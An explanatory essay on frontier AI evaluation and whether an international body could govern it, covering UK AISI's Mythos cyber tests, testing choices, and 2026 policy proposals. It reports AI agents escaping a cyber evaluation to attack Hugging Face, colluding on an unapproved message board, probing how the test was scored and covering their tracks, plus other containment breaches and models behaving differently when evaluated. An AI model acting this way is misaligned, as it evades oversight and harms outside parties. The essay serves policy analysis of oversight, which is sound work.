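# Can an international body govern frontier AI when national interests decide which risks are tested?

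## How frontier AI is tested, and who does it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. A system that helps a program's owner find and fix flaws can also help an attacker find them, and chemistry and biology pose much the same problem. Several governments have therefore set up institutes since 2023 to measure what these systems can do. The institutes run evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's capabilities, its behavior, or how well its safeguards hold. If the developer agrees, they test a model before its release, which is called pre-deployment testing.

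Nearly every one of these institutes answers to a single government and is likely to test for what that government fears. Some people conclude that testing needs an international body, but others doubt that such a body would be any freer of national interests. Those interests matter because tests leave considerable room for somebody's priorities to shape them.

### From a worry to a test result

One worry is that AI could help with a cyberattack. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model's developer, the American company Anthropic, had judged it too dangerous for general release. UK AISI found that the model could take over a simulated company network from start to finish on its own. That finding depended on a series of decisions, most of which could have gone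 differently.

A test first needs a threat model, which states who or what could cause harm with an AI system, and by what steps. "Cyberattack" is too vague to test, because the attacker could be a teenager who cannot write malware, an intelligence service that already writes it and wants to work faster, or the AI system itself, acting outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily stop (loss of control). UK AISI's result applies to an attacker who already has access to a weakly defended network and tells the model to carry out the rest of the attack. The institute gave Mythos both the access and the instruction, so the result is no evidence of whether the model would attack anything unasked. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in its *Best Practice* (2026), advises evaluators to decide why they are testing before they do anything else,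 because the purpose affects every later choice, including scoring and reporting.

Testers then have to turn the threat model into tasks. UK AISI used two kinds. In "capture-the-flag" challenges, which each test a single skill, the model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded at 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Real attacks chain together dozens of steps, so UK AISI also built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Attacking it takes 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

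The simulation had no active defenders, no defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. UK AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended systems, and said it could not tell how the model would fare against well-defended ones. A government worried about its power stations would want a different test, such as UK AISI's "Cooling Tower", which simulates the kind of network that runs industrial machinery. Mythos failed to complete it, but got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure reveals little about its ability to attack the machinery.

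The people who write the tasks need not work for the government that uses them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a 600-question chemistry test that Scale AI developed with the American testing body. Existing tests had concentrated on openly harmful requests, but this one targets requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose, so it assumes a different threat model. Convenience also influences the choice of tasks. The Network warns that when evaluators automate the scoring, they tend to move towards tasks a machine can score easily, even if those tasks don't measure what they wanted to know.

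A test score means little until someone decides what score is too high. UK AISI reported a complete takeover in three attempts out of ten, but it set no pass mark and left readers to compare the figure with those for other models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed on the idea of thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 post on the OECD's AI policy site, proposed that the institutes help determine those thresholds. The post also discusses compute thresholds, which are based on the processing power that goes into a model. These identify which models should be tested, but not what result would be unacceptable.

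Even a clear threshold can be hard to apply, because the samples are often small. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its score on similar questions could plausibly lie anywhere from 74% to 89%. The same kind of calculation for Mythos's three successes in ten attempts gives a range of roughly 11% to 60%. A government that had set its threshold at a 50% success rate could not have told whether Mythos had crossed it. It would have had to pay for more attempts or decide how to treat the model despite the uncertainty.

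Thresholds also become outdated as models improve. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the cyber abilities of AI models were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* that Mythos and an OpenAI model then performed better than even the shorter estimate implied, though nobody could yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

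Testing requires access to the model, and the company mostly decides what access to give. The most limited kind, "black-box" access, lets testers send requests and read the answers. "White-box" access lets them examine the model's inner workings. It also matters whether they see the model before or after the developer has tuned its behaviour. *AI Safety Institutes* notes that black-box access may not be enough for a thorough evaluation. An institute without legal powers has to rely on the company's cooperation, and *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) reports the fear that this dependence on good relations could make the institutes less impartial.

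Testers also get access only to a particular version of a model. A month after the first test, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The increase from three in ten could be luck, but the newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A certificate for the April version would have been a poor guide to what the May version could do.

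Evaluators also choose whether to switch off a model's safeguards, the refusals and filters that a developer adds. Testing without safeguards measures what the model is able to do, while testing with them comes closer to measuring what an ordinary user could get out of it. Both are worth knowing, and the Network asks evaluators to record and justify their choice.

Once testers have access to a model, they must decide how hard to work at drawing out its full ability, a process specialists call elicitation. This effort can change the result a great deal, because models often fail a task when the instructions are clumsy or they have too little time. UK AISI let Mythos spend up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, on an attempt at The Last Ones. Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit, and the institute expects that a larger budget would have raised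 its score, so the published figure probably understates its ability. An evaluator who is short of money may therefore report a safer-looking model only because it could not afford more testing. But a tester who adjusts the instructions until the score goes up may have fitted them to those particular questions. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests adjusting on 70 to 80 per cent of the questions and reporting results only from the rest.

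A model's behavior can also make test results misleading. The model may score well by finding the answers online, or behave differently when something in the task suggests that it is being evaluated. The Network advises evaluators to read the records of what the model did, but acknowledges that a model may be aware of an evaluation even if its text shows no sign of it.

On publication, ISED recommends openness by default, including about the evaluator's own ties to the developer. As exceptions, questions about making weapons, methods for getting round model safeguards, and a good part of any test set should stay private. Published test questions tend to end up in the training data of later models, which ruins the test. ISED also separates what the public may see from what trusted governments may see, and both from what the developer needs to repair the model. These are sound reasons for secrecy,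 but an outsider who sees nothing cannot tell whether they apply. In August 2026, Congress began asking why the US government's testing body had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed, according to ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

When a test finds a serious problem, the developer often decides what to do about it. Marta Granados Hernández, a Google policy fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), writes in an opinion piece for the center that UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that these were fixed before the model's release in 2025. That is an impressive outcome, but it depended on OpenAI's cooperation, because UK AISI has no power to impose a decision on a company or a government. Its Mythos report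 ended by advising possible victims to install security updates, control who has access and keep logs.

A testing agenda is the set of risks that a body chooses to test for, together with the budget, thresholds and publication rules for each. Two institutes may both test for cyber risks but learn quite different things if one funds ten long attempts and publishes the results while the other funds two short attempts and doesn't publish. National interest can influence any of these choices, and it perhaps matters least in the list of topics, where it is easiest to spot.

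Gaps need not come from politics either. The Network's joint guidance leaves out tests of model safeguards, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a human being do something harmful. It covers automated tests because new evaluators are likely to start with those. National bodies fill some of the gaps in their own time: on 24 November 2026 the American one published a draft on measuring help to users, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until 22 February. ("SI" is for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.)

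### The bodies that exist

The US testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. It tests models before release by agreement with their developers, including Google, Microsoft and xAI (ABC Color, *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA*, 2026). It also writes voluntary guidelines for other testers. Its annual budget is $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

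UK AISI also tests models by agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and cannot compel any of them to take part. According to Granados Hernández, UK AISI was the only body outside the United States given access to Mythos to assess its safety.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act, which lets it demand information from developers, evaluate their models, ask for corrective action and impose sanctions. According to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, written around the end of 2024, the office was the only one of these bodies with regulatory authority, but its safety unit was unlikely to have the staff and money to test on the same scale as the others.

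The Network joins the testing bodies of nine countries and the EU, including the three above. Its members do the testing, and its guidance is not binding. Members still represent their governments when they meet. NIST (2026) announced that the US centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) assesses evidence for UN member states. It does not test models, and it can only advise.

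### What "govern" can mean

These bodies do such different things that the word "govern" hides more than it tells. An international body might do any of five things.

- It might assess evidence, as the UN Panel does: collect what others have found and tell governments what it amounts to. For that it needs good scientists and something to read, and it depends on what testers choose to publish.
- It might set standards for how to test, what to report and which results count as dangerous. The Network has made a start on the methods. Agreement on danger thresholds would be harder, since a threshold commits a government to a view of its own companies' products.
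- It might test models itself. Then it would need the companies' consent, or a law that dispenses with it, and for some risks it would need state secrets as well. As *AI Safety Institutes* points out, certain tests that touch on national security may be open only to government bodies with authority to handle sensitive information.
- It might verify compliance, which means checking, without relying on trust, that a state or company is doing what it has agreed to do. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for nuclear material. Verification presupposes an agreement with something in it to check, and a right to look.
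- It might punish breaches. The EU AI Office can do so because the EU's member states have given the Union power to make and enforce law. No world body holds comparable power over AI developers.

The list runs roughly from the functions that burden a government least to those that burden it most, and a state that welcomes a panel's report may well refuse an inspector. A body can also perform one function without the others. UK AISI tests models but has no power to punish, and a body could set standards for decades without ever examining a model. So whether an international body can govern frontier AI may depend on whether the task is gathering evidence or carrying out inspections, and national interests may badly distort one function while barely affecting another.

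There are three broad views on who should oversee frontier AI. Some people favor an international body, because they believe that the harm crosses borders and that a national institute looks first for the dangers its own government fears. Others would leave oversight to national governments, which they argue have the legal power, classified information and working relationships with companies that serious testing requires. A third group takes a middle position, in which national institutes do the testing but follow standards they set together, so that one country can rely on another's results.

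## The case for an international body

Supporters of an international body often compare AI with other dangerous industries. In mid-September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, argued that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). The article appeared days after Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, publicly warned about the speed of AI development.

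The comparison gives governments a reason to act, but not to act together, since countries mostly regulate their own arms makers. Supporters base the case for joint action on four claims: that the harm crosses borders, that a state has a conflict of interest when it tests its own companies, that states without frontier companies cannot test at all, and that rivals will not slow down alone.

### Harm that crosses borders

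In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers around the world. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated during the test, which was a cyber evaluation. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. They also tried to cover their tracks, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*.

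OpenAI's technical report on the incident and Fortune's coverage of it show that OpenAI did not know what its own test had done until a week after the attack ended. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. The detailed reports came out on 26 August.

Because both companies are American, the break-in is good evidence that a test can harm outsiders but weak evidence that the harm crosses borders. An incident in Australia is better evidence of cross-border harm. On 23 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorized access in June to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest of the month's events, lists this among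 a wave of containment failures, in which models got out of the closed environments their developers had built. Days after Albanese's disclosure, OpenAI disclosed further incidents involving US federal agencies.

A statistics portal is a fairly modest target, and Fladgate reports nothing to suggest lasting damage. But about three months passed between the access and Albanese's announcement, and the system belonged to a government with no authority over how an American company runs its tests. Google, Anthropic and Meta, as well as OpenAI, confirmed containment failures. Anthropic's Claude had breached three companies' systems after a configuration error gave it internet access.

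On 21 September the UN Panel published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*, the Panel's scientists concluded that agents may become advanced enough to understand the limits developers set for them and get round them, and that people had neglected basic security. The Panel did not predict a serious loss of control, but it recommended several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power, including limits on the tools agents can use, monitoring, and a way to cut agents off. Fladgate reports that the day before the brief was published, an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

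Others see the same events as ordinary failures. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, blamed the company's management for the Hugging Face break-in, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that the recent incidents mostly reflect bad engineering. They may be right, but a badly run company can still harm people in other countries, just as a badly run chemical plant can poison a river that crosses a border. Their diagnosis is a stronger argument against creating a new institution, because countries already have laws against negligence and computer intrusion. If the problem is carelessness, enforcing those laws might be enough.

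The break-in at Hugging Face poses another problem for supporters because it happened during a test. A rule that every model must pass an evaluation before release would not have prevented it and might have led to more tests of the same sort. Rules on how to contain models during testing would have been more relevant.

### The conflict of interest

A government that tests its own companies' models may be counting on those companies for growth, tax revenue and military advantage. A damning result could reduce all three. The case for an international body doesn't depend on officials falsifying results. They could set the danger threshold a little high, pay for fewer attempts at a task, or keep an embarrassing result private, and an outsider would struggle to distinguish these choices from thrift or proper secrecy.

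Governments are open about wanting both the benefits of AI and rigorous testing. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which nine governments signed in November, calls AI development and adoption "unprecedented drivers of economic, scientific, and social progress for our nations" and later promises rigorous evaluation. The signatories may well mean both, but when a test threatens to delay a product, they have to put one ahead of the other.

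The conflict is only partial, because a country's own citizens are often the first to suffer when its AI companies' safeguards fail. Hugging Face and the US federal agencies were American victims of an American developer, so the US government has a selfish reason to want OpenAI's agents better contained. It has less reason to worry about risks that fall mostly on people in other countries, and the argument for outside testing is strongest for those risks.

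### One budget and two tests

Even a government with no companies to protect could neglect harm abroad because it answers to its own voters. A group of AI leaders, Nobel laureates and former heads of government wrote in The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) that "A government's first responsibility is to protect its citizens." A government can follow this uncontroversial principle and still choose the wrong test from the world's point of view.

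In this hypothetical example, a state can afford only one of two equally expensive tests. Each would reveal a problem that the developer would then fix. The table shows, with invented numbers, how much expected harm each fix would avert.

| | Harm averted at home | Harm averted abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Test B | 12 | 48 | 60 |

The state picks test A because 24 is more than 12. Test B would be better for the world as a whole, since it averts twice as much harm. Nobody has acted in bad faith, so more honest officials would make the same choice.

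The example's case for an international body assumes that the body would count every country's losses equally. A real one would have to bargain with its members, and the state that hosts the developer would have a strong position if it could deny the body access to the model. Suppose the body ends up counting harm to the host state *w* times as heavily as harm to anyone else. Test A is then worth 24*w* + 6 and test B is worth 12*w* + 48, which are equal when *w* is 3.5. If *w* is higher, the international body picks test A, as the state did on its own.

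There are also remedies other than a shared institution. If the home state switches from test A to test B, it loses 12 units of protection and the rest of the world gains 42. If governments could put a price on these units, the other governments could pay the home state the equivalent of 20 units to run test B, and everyone would be better off. Or they could pay for test B, so that the home state could run both tests.

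It is hard to get anyone to pay for test B. The 48 units of harm it averts abroad, spread evenly over 96 countries, come to half a unit each. No single country would find the test worth buying, and each would rather let the others buy it. An international body with a regular budget and compulsory contributions is one way to overcome this, and that may be a better argument for it than the hope that its staff would be more impartial.

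The example also depends on a sharp difference between the two tests. If test B averted 25 units at home, the state would choose it on its own. Some real risks may be like that, since an agent that escapes from a test can attack a domestic company as easily as a foreign one. Real governments also don't have a table of these numbers. They would disagree about them, and an international body would have to settle that disagreement before it could choose a test.

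### Countries without frontier companies

Most governments never have to choose between test A and test B, because they have no frontier developer under their jurisdiction. Some of them can still do some testing, however. Singapore has an AI safety institute that helps develop evaluation tools, and OpenAI has highlighted its work. The UK AISI has tested leading American models before release.

Countries with such institutes can still test only what foreign companies, and sometimes foreign governments, let them test. In October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block that had kept American companies from giving UK AISI early access to their models, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. UK AISI's money and skill could not make up for the lack of early access. A country with neither an institute nor a close relationship with Washington is even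 worse off.

An international body could pool the expertise of many countries and negotiate for access on their behalf. Like UK AISI, though, it would start with no right of access unless the states that host the developers granted one. A country can also try to depend less on other states' permission. In its *International strategy for safe and responsible AI transition* (Government.nl, 2026), the Dutch government planned both to work with international partners and to strengthen Europe's own AI capacity.

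### Rivals that will not slow down alone

Two rival developers may each be willing to slow down if the other does too. But whichever slows down alone loses ground, and neither can see inside the other's data centers, so both continue at full speed even though they would prefer a slower race. Two governments deciding whether to restrain their companies face the same problem. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has this in mind when he warns of a "race to the bottom on AI safety", quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

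People inside the companies make the argument too. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies asked for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier development if the risks outpaced human oversight (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the leading companies coordinate on safety standards and that democratic and authoritarian governments coordinate with each other. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his call to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, disagreed because he thinks companies already have strong reasons of their own to move at a safe pace.

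That month, OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model over safety concerns, though no treaty obliged it to. This supports Zuckerberg's view, since companies evidently sometimes hold back on their own. But withholding one model is much easier than staying behind for years while a competitor sells something better, and OpenAI can reverse its decision whenever it likes.

Private agreements between the companies also face a legal obstacle. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from US competition law so that developers could coordinate on safety. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests because the coordination might entrench the few companies already in the lead. That worry is fair, and it makes a public body look more attractive, because governments could set a common pace rather than leave it to the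 companies that profit from it.

To solve this problem, however, a body would have to verify for each side that the other had slowed down. Common test methods would be useful for other purposes, but they would give neither rival much reason to trust the other.

### The September statement

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly in New York, Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories are the president of the European Commission and leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. Neither the United States nor China signed.

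The statement remained open to other signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day after the launch. One more country may have joined, or Finland may have been counted twice because its president and prime minister both signed.

The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments and regional organizations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

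Of the five functions an international body might perform, the proposed institution would clearly set standards. It would also have some part in verification, but the cautious word "enable" could mean either sending inspectors or designing methods that states use on one another. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, which suggests he had inspectors in mind. The institution would also call states together, a diplomatic task outside the five functions. The text includes nothing about punishing breaches.

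The leaders want evaluators to be independent and qualified, but they do not propose that the new institution test any models itself. Their plan therefore leaves much of the conflict of interest in place, since a national institute could count as a qualified evaluator while still answering to the government that hosts the developer. Common standards would make it harder to set a lenient threshold unnoticed, but they would not determine which tests the institute runs.

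The thresholds would also be hard to apply. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, the statement is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. Even if thresholds were set, a sample as small as UK AISI's ten attempts with Mythos could leave it unclear whether a model had crossed one, and governments that wanted to avoid a meeting could argue about that for a long time.

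Amodei presented a more detailed list of proposals to the UN Security Council on 23 September. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) reports that he wanted to begin with narrow agreements every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He then asked for evaluation and verification systems that would let states see what frontier models can do and check one another's commitments. He also asked for global standards on testing for loss of control and misuse, and a system for reporting serious incidents. This order is sensible because governments are unlikely to find a much easier agreement than a ban on designing biological weapons.

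### The scientists' letter

About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, published an open letter on 13 October. They asked for an international body with a narrower job than the one Stubb and Støre had proposed. It would set containment standards for models with advanced cyber abilities and keep a registry of significant security incidents. The scientists think the registry should eventually be public.

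The summer's incidents explain this focus. A University of Toronto professor said that fears about models breaking out during tests had directly prompted the letter, according to *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026). The signatories want developers to begin by "air-gapping" such models, physically cutting them off from any outside network, and to put the tests under independent oversight. They also ask companies to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments work out a formal system. They consider voluntary promises insufficient, such as the White House safety accord that six large American companies had just signed, which had no means of enforcement.

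The letter would make two of the five functions international. The body would set standards for how to run a test safely, but not for which results are dangerous, and its registry would help governments assess evidence. Independent oversight of the tests could become verification if the overseers were allowed to inspect a developer's facilities. The scientists do not propose that the body test models or punish anyone.

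This modest plan matches the evidence better than the September statement does. An air gap might have stopped the agents from reaching Hugging Face. A registry would clearly have been useful in the Medicare case, where the public learned of the access months later, although it would be only as good as the reports that companies chose or were forced to file. The OpenAI agents broke out of a cyber evaluation, so the letter also covers a danger that requiring more testing could make worse.

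Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, has said that the EU's AI Act is sufficient to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that governments have lost control of the companies, not the technology, and that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while those companies carried on. He would rather have the EU and the United States enforce their existing laws, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions. The scientists' request for immediate containment partly answers his point about delay, but until governments act, containment depends on the same voluntary cooperation that the letter calls inadequate.

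Governments have since moved slightly toward what the leaders and scientists wanted. Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Hugging Face, signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November. Five of those governments had also backed the September statement. The signatories promised to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a common format and to build a shared public repository. They also agreed to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. They did not commit to a new international institution, and they promised to follow safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognize.

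## The case for leaving oversight to national governments

Many people think safety standards belong with national authorities, where the governments that signed the Paris Declaration left them. The Trump administration has preferred to deal directly with American companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for a standard-setting forum led by the United States, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has supported an American standards body, according to CEPA. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) argue in *Global AI governance* that proposals for an ambitious new world body take too little account of rivalry between states and the poor record of existing institutions. However, they would strengthen and connect existing international institutions rather than leave oversight to national governments.

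The strongest case for national oversight is that a government can force companies to cooperate and knows things about weapons that it will never tell a rival. It can also act long before a treaty is finished. A government that fails can lose office, and another government may notice its mistakes.

### The power to compel

An international inspector can enter a company's offices only if the local government allows it. That government has courts and police, and can fine the company or stop it from trading. Any oversight beyond what companies volunteer therefore depends on a state at some point. But two American measures from 2026 show that a government can have this power and still be far from using it.

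On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the board would receive the reports. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and, to a large extent, how its models are tested.

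White House officials met the signatories again on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date.

In early July, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), the first American law to require independent audits of large AI developers. The bill had passed the state's House 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk.

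| | White House Accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | The six that signed | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Outside auditor | Promised by 31 December 2026 | Compulsory every year from 1 January 2028 |
| Who sees the findings | A committee of the company's board | The public, in redacted form |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |

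The Illinois audits are narrow. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to write a safety framework, define its own danger thresholds, and follow the framework. The auditor checks whether the company has done this but need not test the model, so a company with a lenient threshold could pass. The company can't hire an auditor in which it has a financial interest, but it may forbid the auditor to take notes or remove documents. State officials receive a redacted report. The maximum fine for a repeat violation is 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large.

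The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The victims need not be American. But the law excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, which might include some of the risks that most worry other countries.

*Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the state's frontier AI law covers any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, which includes practically every major developer in the world. A government can therefore compel foreign companies that don't want to lose access to its market, though small, poor countries lack that leverage.

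The federal government may yet limit what states can do. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would bar new obligations on developers in three areas, including third-party audits. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants stronger state laws to stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). There is still no comprehensive federal AI law, and the US government, which has the most power over frontier developers, has mostly relied on their promises, including in the voluntary review of new models that Trump set up by executive order in June 2026.

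Supporters of an international body may reply that states can delegate their power, as the EU's members did when they let the EU AI Office sanction developers. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes keeping domestic law as the base and having an international agency monitor each country's system. Countries without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips. The argument from compulsion therefore still holds, but it shows only that an international body would have to work through national law, not that governments would use their power without such a body.

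### What governments will not share

Some tests depend on secrets. If a government wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the most useful questions probably concern the steps at which real weapons programs got stuck. Intelligence services and weapons scientists may know those steps, but a list of the questions would show an attacker what to work on. Similarly, a good way to test whether a model can discover unknown software flaws is to see whether it finds one that an intelligence service has discovered and kept secret.

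A government asked to give such material to an international secretariat would have to assume that every member, including its rivals, might eventually see it. It would probably refuse, and the secretariat would have to build weaker tests from public information.

According to CEPA, government institutes can add to the companies' own testing partly because they have access to national security information. The United States has also run a classified testing process since June. In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new federal AI task force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). That appointment is unlikely to make it easier to share test material with China.

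Some governments do share secrets with each other, however. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up UK AISI, calls its partnership with the US government "very robust". CEPA attributes this to the Five Eyes network, through which the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence. A body made up of close allies could perhaps run tests that a worldwide body could not. But it would leave out China, the only other country with several frontier developers.

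Governments could also keep a test secret and share only the result. Bradley can imagine warnings going to China about a catastrophic risk, such as a model that could help build a biological weapon. If the model were American, the Chinese government would have good reason to believe the warning, because the US government would gain little by inventing a danger in an American product. China would have much less reason to believe an American assurance that a model was safe, because a classified test conceals what the testers tried and how hard they tried. Sharing only results therefore works better for warnings than for assurances, unless testers can prove what they did without revealing the questions.

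The argument also covers fewer risks than it first appears to. Testing whether an agent can escape its enclosure doesn't obviously require state secrets, and METR, a non-governmental body, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. Apollo Research, a London start-up, specializes in testing whether models deceive people. Even UK AISI, with its links to American intelligence, publishes methods and findings on Inspect, its open-source testing platform.

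This is the best argument against an international body doing its own testing for risks from biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and the most advanced cyberattacks, and none of the replies defeats it. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, and it gives governments little reason to oppose a body that sets containment rules or keeps a registry of incidents.

### Answering to voters

Voters can remove a government that ignores a danger, but the officials of an international secretariat answer to voters only through its member governments.

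AI now matters in American elections. In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. The poll is weak evidence of demand for better testing, though, because it asked about AI and data centers together, and people may object to data centers for reasons unrelated to testing. A September letter to Congress from 26 state attorneys general of both parties was more specific, asking for federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts and based on consistent benchmarks (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework*, 2026).

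Countries may also want different things from regulation. Roberts and colleagues note that every G20 member supports fairness in AI. The EU applies that principle to facial recognition by banning it, while China, in the name of social stability, permits systems that recognize people's ethnicity. An international body would have to choose between these policies or write a standard vague enough to allow both.

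But voters can only punish failures they know about. If a government tests a model in secret, the public cannot judge whether it did the job well, so the argument for classified testing weakens the argument that voters hold governments accountable. Australians also had no vote on how the United States supervises OpenAI, whose agent got into their Medicare statistics portal. The accountability argument has little force in China, where the government does not face competitive elections. Accountability to voters is a good reason to leave mainly domestic risks to national governments, but it does little to protect people from risks created by another country's companies.

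### Weeks against years

National institutes can move fast. CEPA reports that UK AISI published its evaluation of Mythos within a week of Anthropic's decision to withhold the model. Treaties take much longer. Roberts and colleagues point out that countries have historically been slow to ratify the conventions of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization that had drafted one on AI by the end of 2023. Belfield favors an international agency but accepts that it and the institutions around it may take years or decades to build.

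This comparison sets quick voluntary action by one state against slow binding action by many. Trump and the six companies signed the White House Accord 11 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The Paris Declaration, also voluntary, took 17 weeks and needed nine governments to agree. Binding rules can take a single government a long time too. In Illinois, compulsory audits begin almost 18 months after the governor signed the law. If the cyber abilities of AI models kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate UK AISI estimated in February, they would double nearly four times in that time.

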